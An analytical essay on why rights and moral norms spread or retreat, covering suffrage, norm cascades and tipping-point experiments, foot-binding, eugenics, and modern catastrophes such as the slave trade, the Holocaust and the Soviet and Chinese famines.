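Women gained important legal rights before they could vote. Under English common law, a husband owned his wife's earnings. In 1870, an all-male Parliament elected only by men let wives keep what they earned. The economists Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt suggested in 2009 that such reforms served men's interests. In their model, a man wants power over his wife, but he doesn't want his son-in-law to have the same power over his daughter. He also cares about his grandchildren's schooling, and mothers with more say at home invest more in it. As education became more valuable, men's concern for their daughters and grandchildren came to outweigh their desire for power over their wives. England began to provide schools for all children in 1870 too, which fits the model. But the timing also fits the spread of liberal ideas, which the model leaves out.

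British women won the vote later, and Acemoglu and Robinson accept that they won it mostly because attitudes had changed. Suffragettes bombed railway stations, but nobody expected them to overthrow the state, and letting women vote would not obviously lead to redistribution from the rich.

Widening sympathy was not the only alternative to revolution, though. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, divides countries by how women came to vote:

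- In about 44 per cent, women gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it.
- In 28 per cent, a conqueror or colonial ruler imposed it.
- In 15 per cent, men and women gained it together.
- The remaining 14 per cent mixed these routes.

Teele argues that, in the gradual cases, politicians facing close elections supported women's suffrage when they expected women to vote for them. Québec's Liberals came to support it in 1939 for this reason, and Chile's conservatives counted on the votes of Catholic women. Suffrage movements made the question a political issue and gave parties a way to reach the new voters. In 32 countries for which Teele had data, governments of the left, centre and right were about equally likely to preside over the reform, which would be surprising if progressive ideals were the main cause. *Conquered or Granted?* also attributes women's suffrage to electoral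 considerations.

Even so, politicians' attitudes helped determine when they would act on their interests. In *Motivation Alignment, Historical Cleavages, and Women's Suffrage in Latin America*, Castillo finds that before the Second World War, women's suffrage in the region required both a likely electoral gain and leaders who were comfortable with how women's votes might affect relations between the sexes. Most countries lacked one or the other.

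Extending the vote also improved people's lives. Grant Miller estimated in 2008 that child deaths fell by 8 to 15 per cent after American states let women vote, as politicians spent more on public health.

### Feeling safe enough to include others

Buchanan and Powell think people include outsiders when they feel safe. They compare hostility to outsiders with the armour that some water fleas grow only if they detect predators while developing. Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly, who reviewed their book in 2019, quote their description of this hostility as a trait that develops only in response to signs of threat. Where such signs are rare, Buchanan and Powell argue, people can also become more inclusive by reasoning about their own norms. They are answering writers who believe that evolution has fixed a narrow limit on human sympathy.

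In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used surveys from dozens of countries to argue that people who grow up without fear of hunger or violence care more about free expression, choice and tolerance, and then demand institutions that protect these. Values shift mainly as older generations die, so the effect can lag decades behind prosperity. In 2017, Sirianne Dahlum and Carl Henrik Knutsen followed countries over time and found no robust evidence that such values make a country more democratic. The values and democracy may occur together because rich countries tend to have both.

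In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris ties a society's values to how it gets its energy. Foragers own little and resent anyone who gives orders. Farming societies depended on heavy labour and secure land, and their members came to accept kings, landlords and the authority of husbands. Societies that burn fossil fuels do better with educated, mobile workers, and their members increasingly believe in legal and sexual equality. Morris writes that "each age gets the thought it needs," because societies with unsuitable values lose out to others. This is a form of cultural group selection, and it gives little assurance that the values that spread are good for people's welfare, since on Morris's account serfdom suited its age as well as equal rights suit ours.

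The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf are a good test because they are rich, mostly safe and use a great deal of fossil energy. All three theories imply that they should have wide rights, at least eventually. But *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) places them among the most autocratic countries in the world. Saudi women first voted in 2015, and only in municipal elections. The Gulf therefore shows that wealth and safety aren't enough to bring wide rights. The leverage explanation easily accounts for this, since a ruler who lives on oil money has little need to bargain with taxpayers. But the case doesn't prove that explanation, because these families ruled before the oil came, and Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil does not generally make a country less democratic.

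Wider rights can also come with losses. Brownstein and Kelly point out that large states and global markets, which developed alongside inclusive values, may have weakened families and local communities. They cite a survey of more than 1.5 million people in 166 countries in which strong social relationships were "virtually necessary" for being very happy. If they are right, people could become lonelier even as their society treats strangers better.

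### Can institutions do the work instead?

Sauer (2019) objects in *Butchering Benevolence* that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to the pessimists they want to refute. If people include outsiders only when life is good, inclusion is least likely where it would help most, among groups that are poor, frightened and killing one another.

A discouraging theory may be true, so the objection doesn't show that Buchanan and Powell are wrong. India is better evidence against them. The violence of its partition from Pakistan in 1947 killed at least several hundred thousand people, and fewer than one Indian in five could read. The constitution of 1950 nevertheless gave the vote to every adult, whatever their caste, sex or religion.

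In *Moral Teleology*, Hanno Sauer argues that Buchanan and Powell put too much weight on empathy, which is weak and favours people close to us. Other feelings are easier to change. People can stop being disgusted by gay couples or interracial marriages, and whole societies have done so quickly. More importantly, laws and other institutions can protect people whom the majority doesn't like. Each generation inherits these institutions and can improve them, so gains accumulate even if human nature stays the same.

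Same-sex marriage illustrates the disagreement. Gay people are a small minority who could not threaten a revolution, so leverage of that kind explains little. The Netherlands became the first country to allow them to marry in 2001, and it is rich and safe, as the security theories would predict. But South Africa did the same in 2006, when it was much poorer and had one of the world's highest murder rates. Its highest court had ruled that the constitution required equal treatment, and Parliament complied, even though surveys at the time found that more than 80 per cent of South Africans thought sex between people of the same sex was always wrong. Singapore, which is far richer and safer than South Africa, did not vote to legalise sex between men until 2022.

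South Africa also poses a difficulty for Sauer. The institutions of apartheid preserved racial domination there for more than forty years, so institutions can preserve wrongs as well as gains. Sauer needs a reason why bad institutions should fail sooner than good ones. He borrows one from Ralph Waldo Emerson, who wrote that "things refuse to be mismanaged for long". In Emerson's examples, a cruel governor's life is in danger and excessive taxes bring in nothing. In these examples, at least, the pressure to improve comes from the victims' ability to retaliate or withhold something.

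### People who could threaten little

When the United Nations began in 1945, about 750 million people, almost a third of the world's population, lived in colonies or other dependent territories. Many of them could put pressure on their rulers. Britain relied on Indian troops and was alarmed when Indian sailors mutinied in 1946, and France fought long wars in Indochina and Algeria before it left. Opinion was also turning against colonial rule. In 1960 the UN General Assembly condemned it by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions.

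Even tiny colonies do not clearly separate these causes. Tuvalu, which became independent in 1978, had fewer than 10,000 people and could not have frightened Britain. But Britain also gained very little by keeping it, and rulers may give up a territory of little value without changing their moral views. Both explanations also fit the case of Portugal, one of western Europe's poorest countries, which held on to its large African colonies until 1974, when officers tired of fighting there overthrew the government. Independence also left many people under new dictators, so it brought self-rule to nations more reliably than it brought rights to individuals.

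Disabled people offer a clearer contrast, because their campaigners couldn't stop the economy and won largely by persuading others. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise a woman whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded", and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in all. In 1990 Congress banned discrimination against disabled people by large majorities, although many businesses objected to the cost. Campaigners had some leverage, since they could vote and embarrass officials, and in 1977 they occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks. But people with severe intellectual disabilities often couldn't campaign, so parents and lawyers spoke for them. Many countries still take the vote away from adults under guardianship.

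Leverage is even worse at explaining laws that protect children. In 1979 Sweden became the first country to forbid parents to hit their children, and dozens of countries have followed. Children can't vote, strike or revolt, and they didn't have to bargain for these laws. Adults have always cared about their own children, so these laws may be only weak evidence of sympathy for strangers, but they do restrict what powerful people can do to weak ones.

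These cases suggest that leverage explains the spread of the vote among men better than it explains most later rights. Groups without leverage have won protection, usually once other people had the vote, free speech and independent courts and could use them on the group's behalf. As with abolition, later rights may therefore depend on the leverage of a group's allies.

### Rights in retreat

The V-Dem Institute asks thousands of experts to rate countries on elections, free speech, courts and other aspects of democracy. In its *Democracy Report*, Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies for 2025. They find that democracy is declining in 44 countries and improving in 18. Freedom of expression has declined most, getting worse in 44 countries and better in 11 over the previous decade. They also report that six of the ten countries newly in decline are in Europe and North America.

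The size of the reversal depends on how one averages. V-Dem scores liberal democracy from 0 to 1, and its measure includes limits on the government's power as well as fair elections.

| What the average counts | Peak | Fall since the peak | Last as low in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| Each person equally | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |

The average score across countries can rise while the average across people falls. If one country of 91 million people falls by 0.2 and nine countries of a million each rise by 0.1, the country average rises by 0.07, but the average weighted by population falls by 0.17. India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, affects the real figures in a similar way. V-Dem now classes India as an autocracy, which probably explains most of the rise in the share of people living under autocracy, from 50 per cent in 2005 to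 74 per cent in 2025.

The United States has a smaller but more sudden effect. Democracy Without Borders reports that the previous year's edition counted 29 liberal democracies, with just under 12 per cent of the world's people. The new edition counts 31, with 7 per cent. V-Dem revises its whole series every year, so the two editions aren't strictly comparable, but most of the drop comes from V-Dem moving the United States, with 343 million people, into a lower category.

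Nord and colleagues prefer to weight countries by population because democracy is rule by the people, and gains in the Seychelles don't make up for losses in India. They are right to do so when judging how many people have lost rights, but counting each country equally is better for testing what causes rights to spread, because India's change of course is one political event, however many people it affects. The same distinction arose over dividing war deaths by population.

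Expert ratings may also exaggerate the decline if experts have become gloomier. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little worldwide backsliding. Their data ended before the recent changes in the United States, where V-Dem's rating of the legislature's power to check the president fell by a third in 2025.

The reversals are hard to explain with the security theories, because Italy, Britain and the United States are richer now than when their democracies were stronger. Buchanan and Powell can answer that people need only *feel* threatened, but unless someone measures that feeling independently, this answer would fit almost any outcome. Sauer allows for setbacks, so a bad decade or two doesn't refute him, but the American case shows how quickly a government can weaken institutions that took generations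 to build. The leverage explanation also fits the timing poorly, because the United States ended conscription in 1973 and its democracy held up for decades afterwards.

### What each explanation says rights depend on

| Explanation | Rights grow or last while |
|---|---|
| Tilly, and the research on conscription | Rulers need taxes and military service from ordinary people and can't cheaply take them by force |
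| Acemoglu and Robinson | The poor can sometimes threaten a revolution, but too rarely to trust promises, and the rich would lose more from revolution than from democracy |
| Doepke and Tertilt | Schooling pays, and mothers with more rights secure more of it for their children |
| Teele | Parties compete for office and expect the new voters to support them |
| Buchanan and Powell, Inglehart and Welzel | People grow up safe from violence, disease and want, and continue to feel safe |
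| Morris | Societies whose members have equal rights outperform the others |
| Sauer | Institutions pass on good norms, and people can resist when institutions fail them |

Small children and many people with severe intellectual disabilities can't withhold taxes, threaten a revolution or reward a party with their votes. Their rights last only as long as other people are able and willing to defend them.

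## How do small groups of reformers change what a society accepts?

Small children couldn't campaign for Sweden's 1979 ban on hitting them, so adults had to persuade other adults that an ordinary part of family life was wrong. A moral entrepreneur is a person or group that works to change what others regard as acceptable. Moral entrepreneurs usually start as a small minority, as the British abolitionists did, but they sometimes win over most of society within a few years. Competition between groups changes norms far more slowly, so moral entrepreneurship could explain why norms changed so much after 1800. It would also support the tracking claim if helpful reforms spread this way more easily than harmful ones.

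### How a campaign becomes common sense

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the spread of a new norm between countries into three stages.

1. **Emergence.** Moral entrepreneurs persuade a few governments to adopt the norm. They often do it by renaming a practice so that it looks wrong. Opponents of female genital cutting made little headway while people called it "female circumcision".
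2. **Cascade.** Once enough governments have adopted the norm, others copy them to look legitimate, to fit in or to be well thought of. In a norm cascade, each new adopter makes the rest readier to follow.
3. **Internalisation.** People take the norm for granted and stop debating it, as most now do with women's right to vote.

Early adopters make the old practice harder to defend. When the United States explained why it still needed land mines in South Korea, it was already treating them as something that required an excuse. By May 1997 about 60 governments, a third of the world's total, supported a ban on land mines, and by the end of that year more than 120 had backed the treaty banning them. The United States, Russia and China opposed it, but Margarita Petrova argues that opposition from great powers can even help such a norm spread.

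Many campaigns never get past the first stage, and a burst of adoptions isn't always a cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink place the tipping point for women's suffrage in 1930, when twenty countries had adopted it, 82 years after the first American women's rights convention. About 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years, roughly ten times the earlier rate. They point out that countries now did so even without pressure from campaigners at home. But those twenty years included a world war, several foreign occupations and the birth of new states. Teele found that conquerors and colonial rulers imposed women's suffrage in many countries, so imitation explains only part of the acceleration.

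### Hidden opinions and thresholds

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran explains why such changes often surprise people. Social pressure leads people to misrepresent what they want, which he calls preference falsification. If everyone who dislikes a norm pretends to support it, each of them sees only supporters and keeps pretending. Once a few people speak up, others find it safer to join them. In Leipzig, about a thousand people joined a protest against East Germany's government in early September 1989, and about 70,000 marched on 9 October. In a poll taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, only 5 per cent of East Germans said they had expected a peaceful revolution, and 76 per cent said it had surprised them completely.

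The sociologist Granovetter (1978) showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* how much can depend on one person. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. The people who act at each step are those whose thresholds are no higher than the number who acted at the step before.

Imagine two villages of ten families, where custom demands ruinously expensive funerals. Each family will switch to modest funerals once enough others have.

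| Village | The ten families' thresholds | Families that switch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| B | 0, **2**, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

In village A, the family with a threshold of 0 switches first. The family with a threshold of 1 follows, then the family with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have switched. In village B, the first family also switches, but no other family will follow a single example. Nine of the ten families are the same in both villages, yet a visitor might conclude that village A had lost faith in expensive funerals while village B was devoted to them.

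Real societies are probably less fragile than village B. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) reports computer simulations in which people act slightly unpredictably, so that someone with a threshold of 2 might occasionally move after seeing only one other person do so. This made the outcome depend less on a single missing person, especially in larger groups. But Granovetter's main point still holds, that we can't safely infer what people want from what they all do. A norm may last even if most people would be glad to drop it, so its survival is weak evidence that it serves them.

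### Tipping points in the laboratory

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on how large a minority has to be to change a convention. The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups. In each round the players met in random pairs, and both typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then sent in confederates who kept using a different one.

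The attempt failed in the five groups where confederates made up 21 per cent or less, and on average only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. It succeeded in the five groups with 25 to 31 per cent, where between 72 and 100 per cent of the other players adopted the new name. In one case, the difference between failure and success was a single extra confederate.

Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 per cent figure is not universal. In their model, it depends on how many past rounds players take into account. Centola was bolder in Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution*, where he told Black Lives Matter and #MeToo to expect slow progress and backsliding before a tipping point, and a large effect after it. But a naming game leaves out most of what those movements face. In the game, neither name was better than the other, nobody thought either was morally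 wrong, and nobody lost power or property when the group switched.

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied something closer to a harmful norm. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. Players were repeatedly paired at random, and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then the players' rewards changed, one player at a time, until everyone would have earned more if all had chosen green. Players still paid a penalty for not matching their partners, and the penalty was largest for those who switched first.

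In their model, switching starts to pay for everyone at this point:

tipping point = ½ × (1 − gain from the better colour ÷ largest penalty)

The tipping point is 30 per cent of the group if the gain is 40 per cent of the largest penalty, but rises to 43 per cent if the gain is only 14 per cent of that penalty.

| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Small gain, large penalty | 43% | 0 of 6 |
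| Larger gain | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Small gain, large penalty, plus a poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Small gain, large penalty, plus a reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Small gain, large penalty, plus faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

Each condition had only six groups, so the smaller differences mean little, but two results matter for the tracking claim. First, when players controlled the penalty, they raised it over time, apparently to avoid losses during a period of change. So people may punish dissent from a norm that makes all of them worse off. Second, most of the players who led a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout, which suggests that reformers often need a motive other than personal gain.

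Moral conflict also involves loyalty to one's own side. Around the 2020 American election, Sönke Ehret and colleagues ran a similar game in which some groups chose between neutral labels and others between partisan images, with identical payoffs. After the researchers changed the incentives, groups with neutral labels moved quickly to the new norm, while those with partisan images stayed divided, which lowered everyone's payoffs. If partisan images can stop a new norm from spreading when players have only a few dollars at stake, we can infer little from a naming game about slaveholders, who had fortunes to lose.

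### The end of foot-binding

For centuries, many Chinese mothers bound their daughters' feet from the age of about six, bending the smaller toes under the sole until the foot was permanently deformed. By one estimate, about a tenth of the girls died. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argues that families could not give up footbinding because a girl with natural feet would struggle to find a husband. A missionary reported in 1865 that some Chinese people thought the custom useless but felt they had to conform.

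Neither imperial edicts in 1665 and 1847 nor criticism from scholars had much effect on footbinding. In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise made the first one safe. If twenty families join, each with a son and a daughter, the twenty girls have twenty possible husbands whatever the rest of the district does. A pledge could therefore work with far less than a quarter of the population. A pledge would also have worked in village B, where one more family promising to act with the first would have brought in all the others.

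In Tinghsien, a rural area south of Beijing, 99 per cent of women born before 1890 had bound feet, but none of those born after 1919 did, according to figures from Mackie's work in Big Think's *How to Change Society*. Mackie hoped pledges would also end female genital cutting in Africa. He later learned that villagers in Senegal had reinvented the technique without hearing of his article.

The pledge explains how families could stop quickly, but it explains less well why they stopped when they did. The largest Chinese anti-foot-binding society had 300,000 members, less than 0.1 per cent of the population, so most families who gave up the custom never joined it. In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives more weight to national honour. Arguments about girls' pain were old, but after China lost a war to Japan in 1895, many educated people felt that foot-binding disgraced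 their country. The reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor in 1898 that foot-binding brought China more ridicule than anything else.

Bossen and Gates, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, doubt that campaigns or elite opinion explain what happened in the villages, where some mothers were still binding feet in the 1930s. They interviewed thousands of rural women and argue that binding kept girls sitting at home, where they could spin and weave. When factory yarn and cloth made that work worthless, mothers had less reason to bind. One woman recalled that when she was seven, her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field and told her that no one would want a girl with big feet. Her mother then walked her home and sat her down to spin. Her account supports both theories, because her mother gave marriage as the reason and put her to work the same day.

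Evidence from Hebei, the province that contains Tinghsien, also counts against the labour theory. *Bound feet*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that in 2018 John Shepherd found no connection there between handicraft industries and the share of women with bound feet. The explanations are partly compatible, since cheap factory yarn could have reduced what families lost by stopping, and pledges could have helped them stop together. In the terms of the colour experiment, a smaller loss brings the tipping point closer.

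These explanations have different implications for the tracking claim. If Mackie is right, the custom trapped families for hundreds of years before parents who wanted the best for their daughters found a way to act on it. If Appiah or Bossen and Gates are right, girls escaped largely because the practice embarrassed the elite or was no longer profitable.

### Reformers who did harm

Finnemore and Sikkink point out that nobody who promotes a norm considers it bad. Eugenics, which meant trying to improve human heredity by controlling who has children, spread much as women's suffrage did. Francis Galton, an English scientist, coined the word in 1883. His followers founded societies, ran university courses and presented sterilisation as modern public health. In the United States, they held "Fitter Families" contests at agricultural fairs. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, and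 about thirty states eventually had one. Denmark followed in 1929, Germany in 1933, and Norway and Sweden in 1934.

Many supporters of eugenics were progressives who believed they were preventing suffering. The German sterilisation law drew on an American model and led to about 400,000 sterilisations. In Britain, where eugenics began, a bill for voluntary sterilisation failed in Parliament in 1931 by 167 votes to 89. Labour members objected that it would target working-class people, and Catholics opposed it on religious grounds. So the people most at risk in Britain had some political protection, which patients in American and German institutions lacked.

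Kuran also applies his theory to Iran's revolution. In 1978, protesters discovered how many others opposed the shah, and by December millions were marching. They included liberals, communists and religious conservatives, who agreed on little except that the shah should go. Some women who didn't normally cover their hair wore the veil to show their opposition. In March 1979, after the shah fell, women marched against an order to wear the veil, but by 1983 the law required them all to do so. The new rulers also lowered the minimum age of marriage for girls, eventually to nine. Many Iranians wanted a religious state, but others had misjudged the movement's aims and helped to create one by joining it, and they now had to hide their opinions.

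### What might favour reforms that help people?

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink suggest that campaigns spread most easily when they concern equal legal rights or bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially if the link between cause and harm is short. If so, cascades would tend to favour human welfare. This may help to explain why campaigns against slavery succeeded in more countries than the campaign against alcohol. But Richard Price objects that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that governments allow. Forced sterilisation also spread, even though it directly harms the bodies of vulnerable people.

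How long a harmful reform lasts may depend largely on whether the public can see the harm and hear from those who suffer it. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933, after voters had watched smugglers grow rich and the government lose tax revenue. Compulsory sterilisation lasted much longer. Most of its victims were poor or shut away in institutions, and some didn't know what had happened to them. Virginia sterilised Doris Buck, whose sister had lost the Supreme Court case of 1927, and told her she was having her appendix out. She spent years trying to have children and learned the truth only in old age. But testimony doesn't always prevent harm, because sincere but false accusations have also started cascades, as in the witch trials.

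Freedom to state an opinion can help people abandon a norm that few of them support. The poll in the colour experiment had this effect, and a study in Saudi Arabia found a similar one with more at stake. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed young married men in Riyadh and found that 87 per cent thought women should be free to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told a random half of them the true figure. A few months later, 16 per cent of those men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other men's wives. But the researchers revealed the husbands' opinion, and if most of the men had opposed women working outside the home, telling them so could have strengthened the restriction.

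Leaving is another way to escape a bad norm, and it can show others how unpopular the norm is. Tens of thousands of East Germans fled through Hungary in 1989, which encouraged the protests at home. But if the family with a threshold of 0 moves away from village A, the other nine families will keep paying for expensive funerals.

These safeguards make a society more likely to notice and reverse a harmful reform, but they aren't part of the cascade itself. Cascades therefore explain the speed of moral change better than its direction. A norm's rapid spread is evidence that people were watching one another, but only weak evidence that the norm was good for them.

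## What moral catastrophes came with modern progress?

Eugenic laws harmed hundreds of thousands of people, but other practices of the past three centuries harmed millions. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) gives three criteria for a moral catastrophe. The wrong must be serious, closer to death or slavery than to insult, and it must happen on a vast scale. Much of society must also share the blame, as people far from any plantation did when they bought goods slaves had produced.

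The moral catastrophes of the modern era might be leftovers from a crueller past, and if so, further progress should end them. But if they depended on the same trade, administration and science that made people richer and healthier, further progress could cause more of them.

### The slave trade in the age of Enlightenment

SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, a database that historians built from records of voyages, gives estimates of how many captives left Africa. They add up to these totals:

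| Period | Captives put on ships | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 1501–1600 | 278,000 | 2% |
| 1601–1700 | 1,876,000 | 15% |
| 1701–1800 | 6,495,000 | 52% |
| 1801–1866 | 3,874,000 | 31% |

The busiest 25 years of the Atlantic slave trade were 1776 to 1800, when ships took just over two million people from Africa. SlaveVoyages has records of about 36,000 of an estimated 41,000 voyages, so these figures involve less guesswork than most historical death tolls. About 10.7 million captives reached land alive, and roughly one in seven died at sea. Nobody has a comparable count of those who died in Africa before boarding or on the plantations afterwards.

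The slave trade grew through long-distance commerce, with insurance, credit and customers who wanted cheap sugar, coffee and cotton. In *Accounting for Slavery* (2018), the historian Caitlin Rosenthal describes planters who compared the output of individual workers and calculated depreciation on the people they owned. Customers who chose the cheapest goods helped spread the benefits of industry, but their purchases also paid for slavery. Belief in human improvement did much less to drive the trade, and opponents of slavery later drew on that belief.

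### Rubber and grain

King Leopold II of Belgium won international recognition for the Congo Free State in 1885, partly by promising to fight the slave trade. He ran the colony as his personal property. When demand for rubber tyres grew rapidly in the 1890s, his agents set quotas for villages and held women hostage until the men delivered. Soldiers cut off hands to prove that they hadn't wasted bullets. Estimates of the population decline range from about one million to ten million or more, because nobody took a proper census until the 1920s. Much of the decline came from disease, hunger and flight.

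Between about five and ten million people died in the Indian famine of 1876–78, after the rains failed. The historian Mike Davis, in *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001), blames British officials who refused to interfere with the grain trade. India went on exporting grain, and merchants used the new railways to move it out of districts where hungry people couldn't pay for it. Yet Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson found in 2010 that once a railway reached an Indian district, drought became much less likely to cause a famine there. Trains take food to whoever can buy it, so they probably saved more lives after the 1880s, when the government began to pay hungry people for relief work more regularly.

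### Did the Holocaust depend on modern organisation?

The Nazi regime and its collaborators killed about six million Jews. In *Modernity and the Holocaust*, the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman (1989) calls modern civilisation a necessary but not sufficient condition of the Holocaust. He denies that the Holocaust was a relapse into barbarism.

In his view, a modern state treats society as a garden that it must design and weed. Its bureaucracy splits a task among many offices, so a railway clerk can schedule a train and an engineer can design a furnace without either deciding that anyone should die. Officials judge one another by how efficiently they reach a goal, and that standard does not exclude murder as a goal.

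Bauman goes further and argues that bureaucrats helped develop the idea of extermination. Hitler wanted a Germany without Jews but, on this account, did not specify how to achieve it. Officials first pushed Jews to emigrate, then planned a reserve in occupied Poland, then spent a year on a scheme to ship them to Madagascar. The British navy blocked that scheme, while conquest kept bringing more Jews under German rule. By October 1941 the officials had turned to killing. Bauman finds it "most shattering" that they arrived at extermination through ordinary problem-solving.

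In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1997), a review essay with the same title as Bauman's book, the historian Dirk Moses replies that Bauman's argument explains how Germans could kill so many Jews but not why they wanted to. The Jews of eastern European villages had no quarrel with Germany, he argues, and only a paranoid ideology could turn them into enemies. Moses also asks why fully modern countries in North America and Western Europe have done nothing similar since. Krupa (2012), in *Auschwitz i nowoczesność*, reports that the historian Yehuda Bauer and other critics also stressed ideology and the irrational side of Nazism.

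Bauman's account also leaves out war and local hatred. In *Editors Introduction*, a survey of the debate, Palmer and Brzeziński note that he says little about the interwar crises or the Second World War itself. After communism fell, archives in Eastern Europe revealed much more about the Jews whom Germans and local helpers shot at close range, often near their homes. Shooting squads killed at least 1.5 million people. They were already destroying whole communities in the Soviet Union in August 1941, which fits badly with the idea that officials gradually ran out of alternatives.

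Rwanda allows a rough test of how much industrial methods mattered. Stone (2019), in *Quantifying the Holocaust*, used railway records to reconstruct Operation Reinhard, in which the Nazis murdered some 1.7 million Jews from occupied Poland, mostly in gas chambers. Geggel, in *1.32 Million Jews Were Killed in Just Three Months During the Holocaust*, reports the historian Christopher Browning's comparison with the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The average rate of killing was higher in Rwanda, but the peak rate was higher in the Holocaust. In approximate figures:

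| Killings | Deaths per day |
|---|---|
| Holocaust, average over four years | 4,100 |
| Rwanda, about 100 days (500,000 to 800,000 deaths) | 5,000 to 8,000 |
| Holocaust, worst three months of 1942 | 14,000 |

Many of the killers in Rwanda used machetes, so genocide doesn't require gas chambers or railways. But Rwanda had a well-organised state. Local officials directed much of the killing, and identity cards recorded who was Tutsi. Rwanda is therefore stronger evidence that genocide doesn't require advanced industry than that it doesn't require administration.

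Bauman could accept much of this. He said that bureaucracy need not lead to genocide. Palmer and Brzeziński quote his later complaint that the historian Ian Kershaw had mistaken his claim about what *enabled* the Holocaust for a claim about what caused it. He was right that efficient institutions offer no protection by themselves. But many countries had such institutions and didn't commit genocide, so ideology and war have to explain why Germany did. *Bauman on the Holocaust* (2021) suggests that his diagnosis really describes a totalitarian state. This narrower reading is more convincing because a state that has crushed all opposition has removed the people most likely to stop it.

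### Famine by plan

The Soviet and Chinese famines resulted more from belief in improvement. Communist leaders thought large collective farms would grow more food and pay for industry, and they had party members in every district to carry out the plan. Between 5.5 and 8.7 million people died in the Soviet famine of the early 1930s. The government kept exporting grain, and in January 1933 it stopped peasants from leaving Ukraine to find food. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin meant to destroy Ukrainians as a nation.

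China's famine followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's 1958 campaign to industrialise within a few years. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) cite estimates of 16.5 to 45 million rural deaths. They found that China still had enough food to avoid mass starvation, and that death rates were higher in places that grew more food per person. They attribute much of this pattern to how the state collected grain. It took more from productive areas and set the amounts in advance, without adjusting them when harvests failed.

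For example, suppose two villages each need 50 tonnes of grain. Planners leave each village 55 tonnes of its expected harvest, but then both harvests are a fifth smaller than expected.

| Tonnes of grain | Richer village | Poorer village |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 100 | 60 |
| Taken by the state | 45 | 5 |
| Actual harvest | 80 | 48 |
| Left to eat | 35 | 43 |

Together the villages grow 128 tonnes and need only 100, yet both go hungry, and the better farmers suffer more. In reality, officials made matters worse by reporting record harvests that didn't exist. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and began purging others who had doubts.

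The same party organisation also taught hygiene and vaccinated children. Chinese life expectancy rose from around 40 years or less in 1949 to about 65 in 1980, despite the famine. Mass mobilisation worked well when leaders chose a good remedy, but was disastrous when they were wrong and nobody dared to tell them.

### What made them stop

| Catastrophe | How long it lasted | What ended it | What happened to the rulers |
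|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic slave trade | About 360 years | Revolts, campaigns, laws and naval patrols | Most kept power |
| Congo Free State | 1885–1908 | An international campaign, after which Belgium took over | Leopold kept his throne |
| Indian famine | 1876–78 | Better rains | Britain ruled until 1947 |
| Holocaust | 1941–45 | Germany's defeat | The regime fell |
| Soviet famine | 1931–33 | Lower grain quotas and a better harvest | The party ruled until 1991 |
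| Chinese famine | 1959–61 | Party leaders gave up the policy | The party still rules |

Hardly any of these rulers lost power because of what they had done. Germany's enemies destroyed the Nazi regime, but they had not gone to war to save the Jews, and the defeat came too late for many victims. According to a Scientific American article summarised in Daily Alert's *Trending Topics*, the largest killing campaign slowed only because so few Jews were left in German-occupied Poland. So selection between societies is a poor safeguard, because a regime can commit an enormous crime and still outlast its rivals.

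Protest inside Germany had some effect on another killing programme. By August 1941, doctors had gassed about 70,000 disabled patients. After families and clergy objected and a Catholic bishop denounced the murders from the pulpit, Hitler ordered a halt, although staff went on killing patients more quietly. The patients had relatives throughout German society, whereas Jews had become isolated. Palmer and Brzeziński describe Bauman's view that separate laws for Jews reassured everyone else that the persecution would not reach them. Bauman thought the best protection was pluralism, in which no single authority can silence the rest.

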